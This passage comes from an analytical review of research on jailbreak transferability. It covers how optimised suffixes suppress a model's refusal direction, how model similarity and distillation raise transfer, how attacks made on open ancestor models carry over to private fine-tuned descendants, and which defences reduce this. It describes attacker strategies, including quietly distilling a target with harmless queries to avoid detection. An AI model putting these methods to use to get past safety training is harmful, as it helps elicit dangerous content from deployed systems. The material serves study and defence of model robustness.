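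Ball and colleagues measured the internal changes directly in a paper that first appeared in October 2025 and was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in June 2026. J. Zico Kolter co-wrote both this paper and the 2023 one. The researchers optimised 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open-weight models: Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters), Vicuna (13 billion), Llama 2 (7 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). They also tried each model's 10,000 suffixes on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 request-suffix pairs per model.

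Their analysis relies on an earlier discovery by Arditi and colleagues (2024) about how models represent harmful requests. Give a model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record its representation at the end of each, and average the representations within each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

*v* = mean(*a* for harmful requests) − mean(*a* for harmless requests)

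Here *a* is the representation at one chosen layer. Adding *v* to the representation of a harmless request makes the model refuse it, and subtracting *v* from the representation of a harmful request makes the model less likely to refuse.

Ball and colleagues then define three quantities. Write *a*₀ for the representation of a request on its own and *a*₁ for its representation with a suffix attached. The request's refusal connectivity measures how far it already points in the refusal direction:

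connectivity = *a*₀ · *v*

The suffix push measures how much the suffix reduces this:

push = *a*₀ · *v* − *a*₁ · *v*

A suffix may also change the representation in ways that have nothing to do with the refusal direction. To measure this, they remove from each representation the part that lies along *v*, which is *p*(*a*) = (*a* · *v* / ‖*v*‖²)*v*, and take the length of the remaining change:

orthogonal shift = ‖(*a*₁ − *p*(*a*₁)) − (*a*₀ − *p*(*a*₀))‖

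For example, suppose a representation has only two numbers and *v* = (1, 0). If a suffix moves a request from (5, 2) to (1, 5), the connectivity is 5, the push is 4 and the orthogonal shift is 3.

The researchers used a logistic regression to predict which pairs would succeed, leaving out each suffix's own request. They also included semantic similarity, which here means how similarly the model represents the new request and the one the suffix was optimised for. The coefficients below show how much the log-odds of success change when a feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages:

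| Model | Suffix push | Refusal connectivity | Orthogonal shift | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3.04 | −1.46 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna | 3.45 | −4.83 | −0.78 | −0.05 |
| Llama 2 | 3.62 | −1.47 | −0.28 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.03 | −0.26 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

All of these are statistically significant except the connectivity coefficient for Llama 3.2.

On Qwen, the coefficient of 3.04 means that one standard deviation of extra push multiplies the odds of success by about 21. For a typical request and suffix, this raises the fitted model's success probability from about 3% to about 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase in push raises the probability from about 0.14% to 0.39%, so even a suffix with an unusually strong push usually fails.

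Semantic similarity between requests matters much less. On Qwen, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplies the odds of transfer by about 1.3, and on Vicuna the effect is slightly negative. A suffix optimised for a request about fraud is therefore not much more likely to work on another request about fraud than on one about weapons. This makes sense if suffixes work mainly by suppressing refusal, whatever the topic.

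The role of the orthogonal shift is less clear. When Ball and colleagues tested each feature by itself, a larger shift was associated with more success on all four models, but once they accounted for push and connectivity, the relationship reversed for Vicuna and Llama 2. Suffixes that change a representation a lot in one way probably tend to change it in others, which makes the effects hard to separate. The effect of connectivity is also hard to isolate. By itself, connectivity predicted failure only on Vicuna, perhaps because a request that starts further along the refusal direction also leaves more room for a push.

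The main result is close to circular. The refusal direction captures much of what makes a model refuse, so it isn't surprising that moving the model away from that direction tends to stop it refusing. The finding still rules out some alternatives, such as that suffixes mostly transfer between similar requests. But it has limited use for predicting transfer to a commercial model, because measuring how far a suffix moves the model away from the refusal direction requires access to the model's representations. An attacker can measure this on a source model and hope that the effect is similar on the target.

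Ball and colleagues also tested whether the correlations are causal. When they changed the optimisation to favour a larger push, the share of pairs that succeeded on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best of six settings. Favouring a larger orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%, in a much smaller sample. In both cases, the strongest settings did worse than the unmodified optimisation. They also had Vicuna reword the requests. Versions less aligned with the refusal direction were easier to jailbreak, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2). These results support a modest causal role for the features, and they all concern transfer between requests to a single model.

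### From the harder model to the easier one

Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen, by trying a sample of suffixes from each model on the other. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder model to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2, where success was very rare. Attacks written by people in red-teaming competitions show the same asymmetry.

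A robust source model may produce stronger attacks. Suppose a model stops refusing once a suffix's push passes some threshold, and Llama 3.2 has a higher threshold than Qwen. A suffix strong enough for Llama 3.2 would then often work on Qwen too, while one that barely works on Qwen would fail on Llama 3.2.

But the asymmetry could arise just because Qwen is the easier target. If 30% of all suffixes worked on Qwen and 1% worked on Llama 3.2, regardless of source, then transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen would be 30% and transfer in the other direction would be 1%. To show that a harder source helps, researchers would have to compare suffixes from different sources on the same target.

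The available evidence suggests that transfer depends more on the target model than on the source. The regression for Llama 3.2 suffixes on Qwen, with coefficients of 1.34 for push and −1.26 for connectivity, looks broadly like the one for Qwen's own suffixes. In the other direction, there were too few successes to find any significant effect. Ball and colleagues also seem to have sampled from all the Llama 3.2 suffixes, including the many that rarely worked on Llama 3.2 itself, so they weren't testing only suffixes that had succeeded against a difficult model. And Meade and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on robust models didn't transfer to other robust models.

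An attacker might still benefit from a source model that is hard to attack by keeping only the suffixes that work on it. Testing this would require a different, more realistic experiment.

### Old suffixes on newer models

A published suffix gives developers something specific to defend against. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publication and expected their examples to stop working. Meade and colleagues mostly avoided drawing conclusions from commercial models because a company could have patched its model against known suffixes without telling anyone.

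Three years later, old suffixes seem to do very little against most new models. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from a firm called Superagent, covers the three models in its title and Claude Opus 4.8 as a comparison. The testers used prompts from the public archive of JailbreakBench, some with machine-optimised suffixes and others written by a model in readable language. They report no successful jailbreaks on three of the four models, but the readable prompts succeeded 11% of the time on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

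The study doesn't list a separate success rate for the suffixes on DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's overall jailbreak score of 93.5 out of 100 implies about 2%, if the two types of prompt count equally. Nemotron's score is 99.5 rather than 100, which is slightly inconsistent with its being one of the three models with no reported successes.

The new models may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Ubicloud's post points out that developers train and tune their models against public tests, so a high score may only reflect that training. When the testers had an AI agent invent new jailbreaks for each model, 9 of 12 attempts succeeded on DeepSeek, 5 of 12 on Kimi, 2 of 12 on Nemotron and 1 of 12 on Claude. The samples are tiny, and the testers counted an attempt as successful if harmful content appeared in the model's visible reasoning, even if the final answer was a refusal. Still, Kimi's results here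 differ greatly from its results on the archive.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports a similar problem with published attacks in general. Its developers couldn't always reproduce the success rates in the original papers, and they suggest that the models tested in those papers may have been more susceptible than newer ones.

Freshly optimised strings are a better test of whether the method still transfers, because no developer can have trained against them. Hofer and colleagues optimised strings on Qwen3-4B that partly transferred to other Qwen models, but succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These strings were prompt injections, which have to make an agent take a specific action. Jailbreak suffixes might do better because they only need to produce a willing answer. Strings that worked more reliably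 on the model they were optimised on might also do better.

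## Studies of model similarity across model families

The strings that Hofer and colleagues optimised on one small Qwen model worked better on other Qwen models than on models from other companies. Perhaps attacks transfer when the source and target models are alike. To test this, researchers need a measure of model similarity and enough pairs of models to see whether transfer increases with it.

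Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) tested the idea on 20 open-weight models in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the conference version of their 2025 preprint. The models come from three families (Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma) and have between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers took 313 harmful requests and 33 types of jailbreak from an existing collection, combined them into 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model. A language model scored these roughly two million answers from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful they were. A prompt's strength on a model is again its average score, and its success is its highest score. For nearly one in five prompts, the ten scores spanned the full range from 0 to 1, so a study that took one answer per prompt could easily have misjudged them.

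### Measuring how alike two models are

The smallest Qwen model represents a prompt with 1,024 numbers and the largest Llama models use 8,192, so there is no simple way to compare the numbers themselves. Angell and colleagues instead compared which prompts each model treats as close to one another. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its representation at the end of each, about four-fifths of the way through the network. For each instruction, they then found the 100 others with the nearest representations. Each instruction has a link to each of its 100 neighbours, and the similarity of two models is

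similarity = links that both models have / links that at least one model has

Here is a small example with four instructions and one neighbour each:

| Instruction | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Sonnet | Limerick | Limerick |
| Limerick | Sonnet | Cake recipe |

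The models share three links. Together they have five distinct links, because they disagree about the limerick, so the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6.

If two models share a fraction *s* of their links, their similarity is *s*/(2 − *s*). The researchers rarely saw a similarity above 0.5, the value at which two-thirds of the links match. Two-thirds is a lot of agreement, since two models that arranged the 10,000 instructions at random would share about 1% of their links.

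Similarity was measured on harmless instructions so that the measure wouldn't just reflect how each model refuses. But the layer was chosen because it predicted transfer best, so the measure was slightly fitted to the results it was supposed to predict.

### A ranking score rather than a transfer rate

For each pair of models, the researchers report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source model than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target, with ties counting as half. A prompt succeeded if its best answer on the target scored at least 0.5. An AUROC of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success on the target no better than chance, and 1 means that every successful prompt was stronger on the source than every failed one.

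The AUROC measures how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts whether it works on the target, which is quite different from a transfer rate. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 prompts work on the source, and only the 100 strongest of them work on the target. The AUROC is 1, but the transfer rate is 2.5%. If instead 90% of prompts work on the target regardless of their strength on the source, the transfer rate is 90% and the AUROC is 0.5.

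Weak prompts can also raise the AUROC. Suppose half the prompts never work on any model, while each of the others has some strength on the source and an even chance of working on the target, regardless of that strength. The AUROC would be about 0.83, even though the source results would only help identify the prompts that never work. High AUROCs between very different models are therefore not very surprising.

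The researchers also average the AUROC over both directions, which hides any difference between them. That difference can be large, and an attacker cares about only one direction. *SoK* (2026), a survey that includes its own comparison of jailbreaks, found that several types of attack succeeded more often on the target model than on the source model.

### A loose relationship

No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. At least among these 20 models, high similarity seems to be enough for the source to predict success on the target, though it isn't necessary. In a talk on the paper, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for something else.

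Model family could explain the link between similarity and transfer. Angell noted that models from the same family tend to be more similar, perhaps because their developers train them on the same data or distil one from another. Of the 190 distinct pairs, 57 are within a family. A stricter test would measure whether similarity still predicts transfer among the 133 cross-family pairs.

The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which the researchers take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The six form 15 pairs, four of them within a family. If models in the same family are very similar and also share most of their weaknesses, those few pairs could account for much of the tighter relationship. Testing more large models from more companies would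 make the finding more convincing.

### Personas and ciphers

Persona jailbreaks, which set a request in a role-play or give a plausible reason for it, transferred far more often than cipher jailbreaks, which encode the request or garble its spelling. Angell and colleagues suggest that natural-language attacks exploit representations that many models share, whereas ciphers depend on features specific to particular models.

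That is plausible, but there are simpler explanations. A cipher only works if the model can decode it, and some of these models are very small. In the talk, Angell showed a model answering a request written without vowels. It gave harmless advice about logging in to another computer, apparently because it hadn't understood the question. Persona prompts were also the most successful type overall. Stronger prompts usually work on more models, so the personas' advantage in transfer may partly reflect their strength. Separating the effect of strength from that of prompt type would require comparing personas and ciphers that were equally strong on the source model.

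Not all personas transfer widely either. Angell recalls that one well-known role-play prompt worked extremely well on three to six of the 20 models but wasn't very strong against the rest.

Researchers also disagree about whether different types of jailbreak work the same way inside a model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) extracted a direction in a model's representations from one class of jailbreak and used it to weaken quite different kinds, which suggests a common mechanism. It found that effective jailbreaks make the model represent the request as less harmful. Angell suspects there are several mechanisms. In his view, suffixes mostly suppress refusal, while personas create a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to be harmless. If he is right, a single similarity score can't be equally informative about every type of attack.

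### Making one model resemble another

Similarity and transfer could be correlated because something else, such as shared training data, causes both. Angell and colleagues therefore deliberately made some pairs of models more similar through distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). The teacher served as the attacker's target and the student as the source model.

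The study used three pairs of models, each with a student and a teacher from different families: Qwen2.5 7B was trained on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B on answers from Qwen2.5 7B, and Qwen2.5 14B on answers from Gemma 2 27B. The training data combined the teachers' answers to harmless instructions with the students' own earlier refusals of harmful requests. Angell said that without the refusals, this kind of training makes a student stop refusing altogether. The preprint reports 52,000 harmless instructions and 5,120 refusals, but Angell gave figures about a tenth as large in the talk.

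For Gemma and Qwen, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the share of matching links rose from about 44% to 59%. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training. When the researchers distilled one Llama model into another, similarity hardly changed, perhaps because the two models were already very similar.

Transfer also rose. The measure was the teacher's average success score on prompts whose strength on the student exceeded a threshold, and it increased in all three pairs at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9.

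The prompts and the teacher stayed the same throughout this test, so no prompt became better at breaking the teacher. Only the set of prompts that counted as strong on the student changed. Suppose 100 prompts are strong on the student at the start and 40 of them work on the teacher. If training makes the student refuse 30 prompts that the teacher also refuses, 40 of the remaining 70 work on the teacher, and measured transfer rises from 40% to 57%. This would still help an attacker, because the student has become a better filter for choosing which prompts to send.

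A second test, in which the attacks themselves differed, shows a more direct benefit. The researchers optimised new suffixes against each student before and after distillation, and those from the distilled students transferred better in all three pairs. The improvement was marginal for the smallest student, close to 50% in relative terms for the next, and larger still for the biggest. Angell thinks student size probably explains this pattern, but with only one student of each size, the choice of models could explain it just as well.

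This is good evidence that distillation causes better transfer. It is weaker evidence that *similarity* does, because distillation also changes a student's style and how it tends to answer, and the rise in transfer didn't closely track the rise in similarity during training. The researchers attribute the weak match to measuring similarity at a single layer. A useful control would be to train the student on a third model's answers. If transfer to the original target rose just as much, resemblance to the target couldn't be the reason. Someone at the talk asked nearly the same question about a related result, and Angell replied that they didn't have the evidence to distinguish the explanations.

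A student can also become safer by learning from a teacher. The role-play prompt that worked on only a few models was one of the strongest attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, with an average strength of almost 0.9, but Llama 3.1 usually refused it. After learning from Llama's harmless answers, Qwen began to refuse it too. Angell presented this as an interesting example rather than a general finding, and it involves only one jailbreak, with an unusually large gap between the models. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that weaknesses deliberately planted in a teacher could also pass to students trained on its answers.

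This method appeals to attackers because the target receives only harmless questions until the attack is ready. A company that looks for harmful requests would see nothing odd, although it might notice the volume. Angell said he knew people working on jailbreaks who had received emails from AI companies asking what they were doing.

Companies can also alter a model's answers slightly to make them less useful for training other models. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) examined one such defence and found that whether it seemed to work depended on their assumptions about how many queries the attacker can make, how much other data they have, and how they use the service.

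### Comparing answers instead of representations

The nearest-neighbour measure needs access to a model's internal numbers, so an attacker can't use it to find the open model most like a closed one. Helm, Liu and Yang, in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared models by their answers instead. They put the same 2,622 prompts to 79 models from some two dozen providers, including closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A separate program turned each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its content. If *A* and *B* are the tables of these numbers for two models, averaged over repeated answers where there are any, with one row for each of *m* prompts, the distance between the models is

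distance = ‖*A* − *B*‖ / √*m*

Models that give similar answers are close together on the map. The researchers then reduced the map to eight dimensions and asked whether a new model's position on it predicts how easily jailbreaks succeed against it.

It does help, most of all when little other information is available. The table shows how well two methods identified the most susceptible quarter of models, with a language model as judge. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 0.25 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

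| Prompts put to the new model | Prediction from nearby models | Counting the new model's own failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

With 50 prompts, testing the new model directly does almost as well as looking at its neighbours. The paper's headline score of 0.94 comes from combining the two methods, with phrase matching as the judge. At 50 prompts, the direct count had 73% of the weight in that combination. The average success rate was 50.9% with phrase matching as the judge and 22.4% with the language model, although the two judges ranked the models in much the same order.

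Harmless prompts placed models on the map about as usefully as a typical category of harmful ones. That fits what Angell and colleagues found with harmless instructions, and both results suggest that a model's weakness to jailbreaks is tied up with how it behaves in general. (The harmless prompts in this study resembled the harmful ones in form, so they weren't quite ordinary conversation.)

Helm and colleagues also tested whether defences transfer. Their defence puts one example of a refused attack in front of every prompt. They chose the best example for each of 23 models and tried it on other models. A defence worked better on models close to the one it was chosen for. A defence taken from the nearest model did about 2 percentage points better than one taken from a random model by the same provider, which did no better than one taken from any model at random.

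The two-point gain is small. One example was the best choice for about 40% of the target models, so most of the benefit comes from finding a good example rather than matching models carefully.

Neither experiment measured whether attacks transfer between models. Two models can each be vulnerable to 30% of prompts with no overlap, so an attacker who knows that a target is susceptible still doesn't know which prompts to send. The study doesn't test whether models that give similar answers also share weaknesses, though that is a reasonable expectation.

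### Similar representations, or similar outputs?

The title of the conference paper attributes transfer to shared representations. This seems to conflict with the theorem of Gupta and colleagues, which implies that two networks with identical outputs are vulnerable to the same text attacks even if they represent the text differently. If the theorem is right, transfer doesn't require shared representations.

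The nearest-neighbour measure can give such a pair a low score. Suppose one network represents three inputs as *A* = (0, 0), *B* = (2, 0) and *C* = (0, 1), so the nearest neighbour of *A* is *C*. A second network divides the first coordinate by ten and gives it ten times as much weight when computing the output, so its outputs are the same. But *B* is now at (0.2, 0) and is the nearest neighbour of *A*. If the nearest neighbours of enough inputs change in this way, the two networks will look dissimilar, although every text jailbreak transfers between them. A similar effect could explain some of the dissimilar pairs with a high AUROC.

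The measure can also be high when attacks don't transfer. Rotating all of a network's representations leaves every distance unchanged, so each input keeps the same neighbours and the rotated network has a similarity of 1 with the original. An attack on the representations themselves would still usually fail to transfer, as Gupta and colleagues showed.

Similar representations of harmless text don't guarantee transfer. An audience member at Angell's talk pointed out that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet refuse quite differently. Angell accepted that one could construct such a counterexample, but said that harmless prompts are a weaker measure of similarity, so finding a correlation even with them is more impressive. That's a reasonable answer, but all 20 models had been through safety training, so the experiment couldn't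 show what happens when only one of the two models has had it.

The theorem and the experiments are consistent if similarity is treated as a clue to how two models will behave. Models from different companies don't compute the same function, and the theorem doesn't cover how they will respond to a strange prompt. But two models that group recipes, poems and coding questions in the same way will probably interpret a role-play in the same way, which makes them more likely to give the same kind of answer. On this reading, the attack transfers because the models' outputs agree.

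I would therefore not go as far as the conference paper, which presents transfer as a result of aligned representations "rather than a fragile byproduct of safety training".

The experiment didn't vary safety training, so it can't rule out safety training as a cause. Meade and colleagues saw resistance in preference-trained models, which suggests that it matters a good deal.

### Data, architecture and post-training

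Models from one company usually share training data, architecture and refusal training, so comparing families cannot easily separate their effects. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), a study of jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, an attack trained against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 succeeded 64.2% of the time on the 72-billion-parameter version, 45.3% on a Llama model and 43.2% on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The paper concludes that models in a family have partly aligned safety patterns, but the larger Qwen may simply be easier to break than the other two models.

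It is more informative to hold the target fixed and change the source. The same paper allows this for four closed models:

| Target | Attack trained on an open model from the same company | Attack trained on a mix of models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 76.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.8% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.2% | 77.8% |

The mix did better every time, so an open model from the target's own developer isn't necessarily an attacker's best source.

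Transfer to Claude looks weaker. Attacks that *JailBound* developed on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5 20.8% of the time, averaged over two sets of requests, and succeeded much more often on several open models outside the Qwen family. The paper lists filters around the commercial service, the size of the model and differences in alignment as possible reasons, but its results can't show which of these matter.

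The cleanest way to separate the causes is to train models from scratch and change one thing at a time. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) comes closest to this. It selects the 10% of prompts to which one model is most vulnerable, then divides a second model's average vulnerability on those prompts by the first model's. The first model's average comes from fresh answers, so that chance results in the selection don't inflate it. A ratio of 1 means the two models are equally vulnerable to those prompts on average. The average ratio was 0.994 for pairs the paper calls "MZ twins" (after identical twins), 0.931 for other pairs with the same training recipe, and 0.918 for pairs with different recipes.

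Changing the recipe therefore lowered the ratios only a little more than repeating the same recipe did. The models' average vulnerability to adversarial harmful prompts was around 0.5, so even an unrelated model would score about half or more. The observed ratios are far above that baseline, but the scale effectively runs from about 0.5 to 1 rather than from 0 to 1.

The remaining differences between models with the same recipe seem to be real, because each model's vulnerabilities were repeatable, with reliabilities of about 0.95. The trained models agreed less with a model from outside the experiment, a released version of OLMo 2, which is a small open model from the research institute Ai2. Across 150 of the trained models, the correlation with OLMo 2 averaged 0.64 after a correction for noise. Something about how Ai2 trained its model evidently matters, but too many things differ in this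 comparison to identify what.

Copies of a model with identical parameters can have different weaknesses. Helm and colleagues gave one small Gemma model 100 different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation), and the success rate of attacks on it ranged from 22% to 80%, as measured by phrase matching. An open model that a company deploys with its own instructions may therefore be a quite different target from the copy on an attacker's computer.

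None of these studies separates the effects of data, architecture and post-training across the commercial models that attackers care about most. Models with a common ancestor are easier to study because researchers know exactly what the models share.

### Distillation between companies

Distillation may also make models from rival companies more alike. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models, and US allegations of large-scale distillation by Chinese developers continued in 2026. Distillation is a standard technique that developers often use on their own models.

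If the accusations are true, some of the best open-weight models were trained partly on the outputs of closed American models that an attacker might want to break. Angell and colleagues' results would then suggest that jailbreaks developed on those open models transfer better to the closed ones, and that the attacker wouldn't need to do any distillation. This is an inference from three small experiments, and no published measurement appears to confirm it for the companies concerned.

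There are reasons to expect a weaker effect in commercial models than in the experiments. Angell and colleagues trained each student on one teacher and tested it straight afterwards. A commercial developer may combine answers from several teachers with a lot of its own data, then add its own refusal training. The low success rate of Qwen attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't show whether the effect is weaker, because that Qwen model dates from 2024 and Claude may not have been among its teachers.

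To test this properly, researchers would need to develop attacks on a suspected student and on comparable models with no history of distillation, then try all of the attacks on the suspected teacher and on other American models. If attacks developed on the student worked better than the others only against its teacher, distillation would be the most likely explanation.

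## Experiments on models fine-tuned from the same open model

A company can build its own chatbot by downloading an open-weight model and fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on the company's own examples. It can then sell access to the chatbot without publishing the new parameters. An attacker can't download the fine-tuned model but can download the original. This is probably the best situation for an attacker who lacks the target's parameters, because the two models start out identical and fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly. This section calls the original model the ancestor and the models that companies make from it its descendants.

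Tan and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models inherit the weaknesses of the original model. They took eight open-weight chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, all with refusal training, and fine-tuned each one separately on five public datasets (two of general instructions, two of programming and one of school maths). They then optimised suffixes for 100 harmful requests on each original model and tried them on the five models fine-tuned from it, which they had not queried before.

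For comparison, they optimised suffixes directly on each descendant and tried suffixes made on a fixed pair of models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. The table gives the average success rate over the five descendants. The "share retained" is the ancestor column divided by the full-access column.

| Ancestor | Full access to the descendant | Made on the ancestor | Share retained | Made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B |
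|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 51% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 32% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 36% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 39% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 37% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 51% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 38% | 9.8% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 56% | 21.8% |

For Baichuan2, an attacker who has only the ancestor model retains 56% (39.6/70.2) of the success that full access would bring. For Llama 2 13B, the share is 32% (9.4/29.6).

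Suffixes from the true ancestor usually worked much better than suffixes from the fixed pair, except for DeepSeek, where the pair did slightly better. The first row isn't a fair comparison, because its pair includes the true ancestor, and the other model in the pair, Vicuna 7B, is itself a fine-tuned Llama 2. In the second row, suffixes from the smaller Llama 2 and Vicuna 7B almost never worked on descendants of the larger Llama 2, so a shared developer and name aren't enough for suffixes to transfer.

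### Inheritance or damage?

Damage from fine-tuning could also explain the descendants' failures. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists a partial loss of the original safety training among the risks of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had damaged the descendants' refusals, attacks would succeed on them whether or not they had inherited anything.

Fine-tuning seems to have made the models very little easier to break. Without an attack, both the ancestors and their fine-tuned descendants complied with almost none of the harmful requests. Suffixes optimised and tested on the ancestors succeeded about as often as suffixes optimised and tested on the descendants (45% against 47.4% for Llama 2 7B, and 72% against 70.2% for Baichuan2).

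Tan and colleagues count a transfer only if the suffix works on both models, so dividing the transfer rate by the ancestor's success rate gives the share of working suffixes that also work on the descendant. This share is about 54% for Llama 2 7B (24.4/45) and 36% for Llama 3 8B (12.4/34), and the other six models fall between 37% and 56%. An attacker who tests every suffix on the ancestor and discards the failures could expect between a third and a little over half of the rest to work on a descendant. Without a re-run rate, it's hard to say how much of the loss comes from fine-tuning rather than chance.

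Readable prompts that another program evolved on the ancestor kept 39% to 79% of their full-access success. An attack that Tan and colleagues built for this setting reached 63% to 89%. Two people read 50 of its successes on one Llama 2 descendant and judged that 37 contained specific harmful content and 13 were vague or incomplete.

The specialised attack often succeeded more than 60% of the time even when the researchers developed it on a model that wasn't the target's ancestor. Versions developed on Qwen 7B did better on DeepSeek's descendants than on Qwen's own. So at least some of the weaknesses the attack exploits are common to several model families, and a high success rate on a descendant isn't by itself evidence that it inherited them.

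### Predicting which suffixes will survive

Tan and colleagues tested whether an attacker could predict which suffixes will work on a descendant. They trained a linear classifier on the ancestor's representations of its optimised prompts, using transfer results from some descendants, and tested it on one it hadn't seen. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy was about 75% or better from roughly the fifteenth layer onward, even when the unseen descendant was the maths model. An attacker could fine-tune a few stand-ins and train the same kind of classifier on results from them, without contacting the real product.

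Whether 75% accuracy is good depends on the proportion of successes in the test data. Only about a quarter of the suffixes transferred from Llama 2 7B to the models fine-tuned from it, so on the raw data, always predicting failure would also be right about 75% of the time. A closely related test used equal numbers of successes and failures, and this one presumably did too, in which case guessing would score 50%.

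The labels are also a problem, because they count a prompt that fails on the ancestor as one that doesn't transfer. Some of the classifier's accuracy could therefore come from recognising which prompts work on the ancestor, which the attacker can find out by trying them. Training and testing the classifier only on prompts that worked on the ancestor would be more informative.

### Light fine-tuning, preference training and compression

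Companies don't all adapt models in the same way. Many use LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Some follow fine-tuning with preference training, and many compress the finished model by storing its parameters less precisely. Tan and colleagues tried their specialised attack on descendants of each kind. These are averages over the eight ancestors, with one general-instruction dataset:

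| Descendant | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75% |
| LoRA | 77% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 67% |
| Fine-tuning, then 8-bit compression | 76% |
| Fine-tuning, then 4-bit compression | 74% |

Only preference training made much difference, lowering the rate by 5 to 13 percentage points depending on the model. This training used an off-the-shelf reward model (which scores answers), so a company that trained specifically against jailbreaks might well see a bigger drop.

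Attacks not designed to survive such changes seem more fragile. *HarmLevelBench* (2024) tested two compressed copies of Vicuna 13B with jailbreaks developed on the full-precision model. Hand-written prompts worked about as well as they had on the original, but the more complex automated attacks worked much less well.

Compression can also create weaknesses that the original model doesn't have. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B with a 4-bit copy. On 300 harmful requests without any attack, compliance rose from 14.7% in the original to 19.0% in the copy, although a different compression method lowered it to 11.0%. The researchers then looked for a suffix that would jailbreak only the compressed copy. On 426 unseen requests, the suffix widened the gap between the two models from 8.2 to 13.6 points, mostly because the original refused more often. The effect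 is modest, but a company that tests the original and ships the compressed copy could still miss a weakness in the copy.

Pictures follow a similar pattern. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary adversarial pictures made using Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model, rarely work on fine-tuned versions of it. An attack designed to survive fine-tuning succeeded on those versions more than 86.5% of the time, as measured by a form of phrase matching. Tan and colleagues adapted the idea to text, where its success rate averaged 25% over the eight families, hardly better than the 22% for ordinary suffixes.

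### Training that breaks the link

The content of the fine-tuning data seems to affect attack transfer more than how much the model's parameters change. When Tan and colleagues added 1,000 examples of harmful requests and refusals to the fine-tuning data, the success rate of their specialised attack fell only from 69.6% to 66.6% on models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B, and from 67.2% to 51.6% on models fine-tuned from Gemma.

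In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with LoRA. They trained copies of three open models on harmful requests followed by random suffixes, to disrupt an attacker's optimisation. Suffixes that had worked well on the original models then had a success rate of zero on the defended copies, though this measure leaves out jailbreaks that the defence could trace, which might hide a few. Training on the same requests with plain refusals cut the success rate of an automated attack aimed directly at the models from 29% to 14% on Llama 3 8B and from 49% to 20% on Vicuna 13B, but didn't reduce it at all on Qwen2.5 7B.

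*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and Akhil P, 2026) found a similar result for prompt injections against Laya, a small open model that reads a text and picks one of several options, for example to sort a customer's message. Khan and Akhil P tested the same hand-written injections on the released model and on their own fine-tuned version. Across 45 types of attack aimed at a particular wrong option, success rates on the two models had a rank correlation of 0.95, so an attacker could use the public model to choose which strings to send to the private fine-tuned one.

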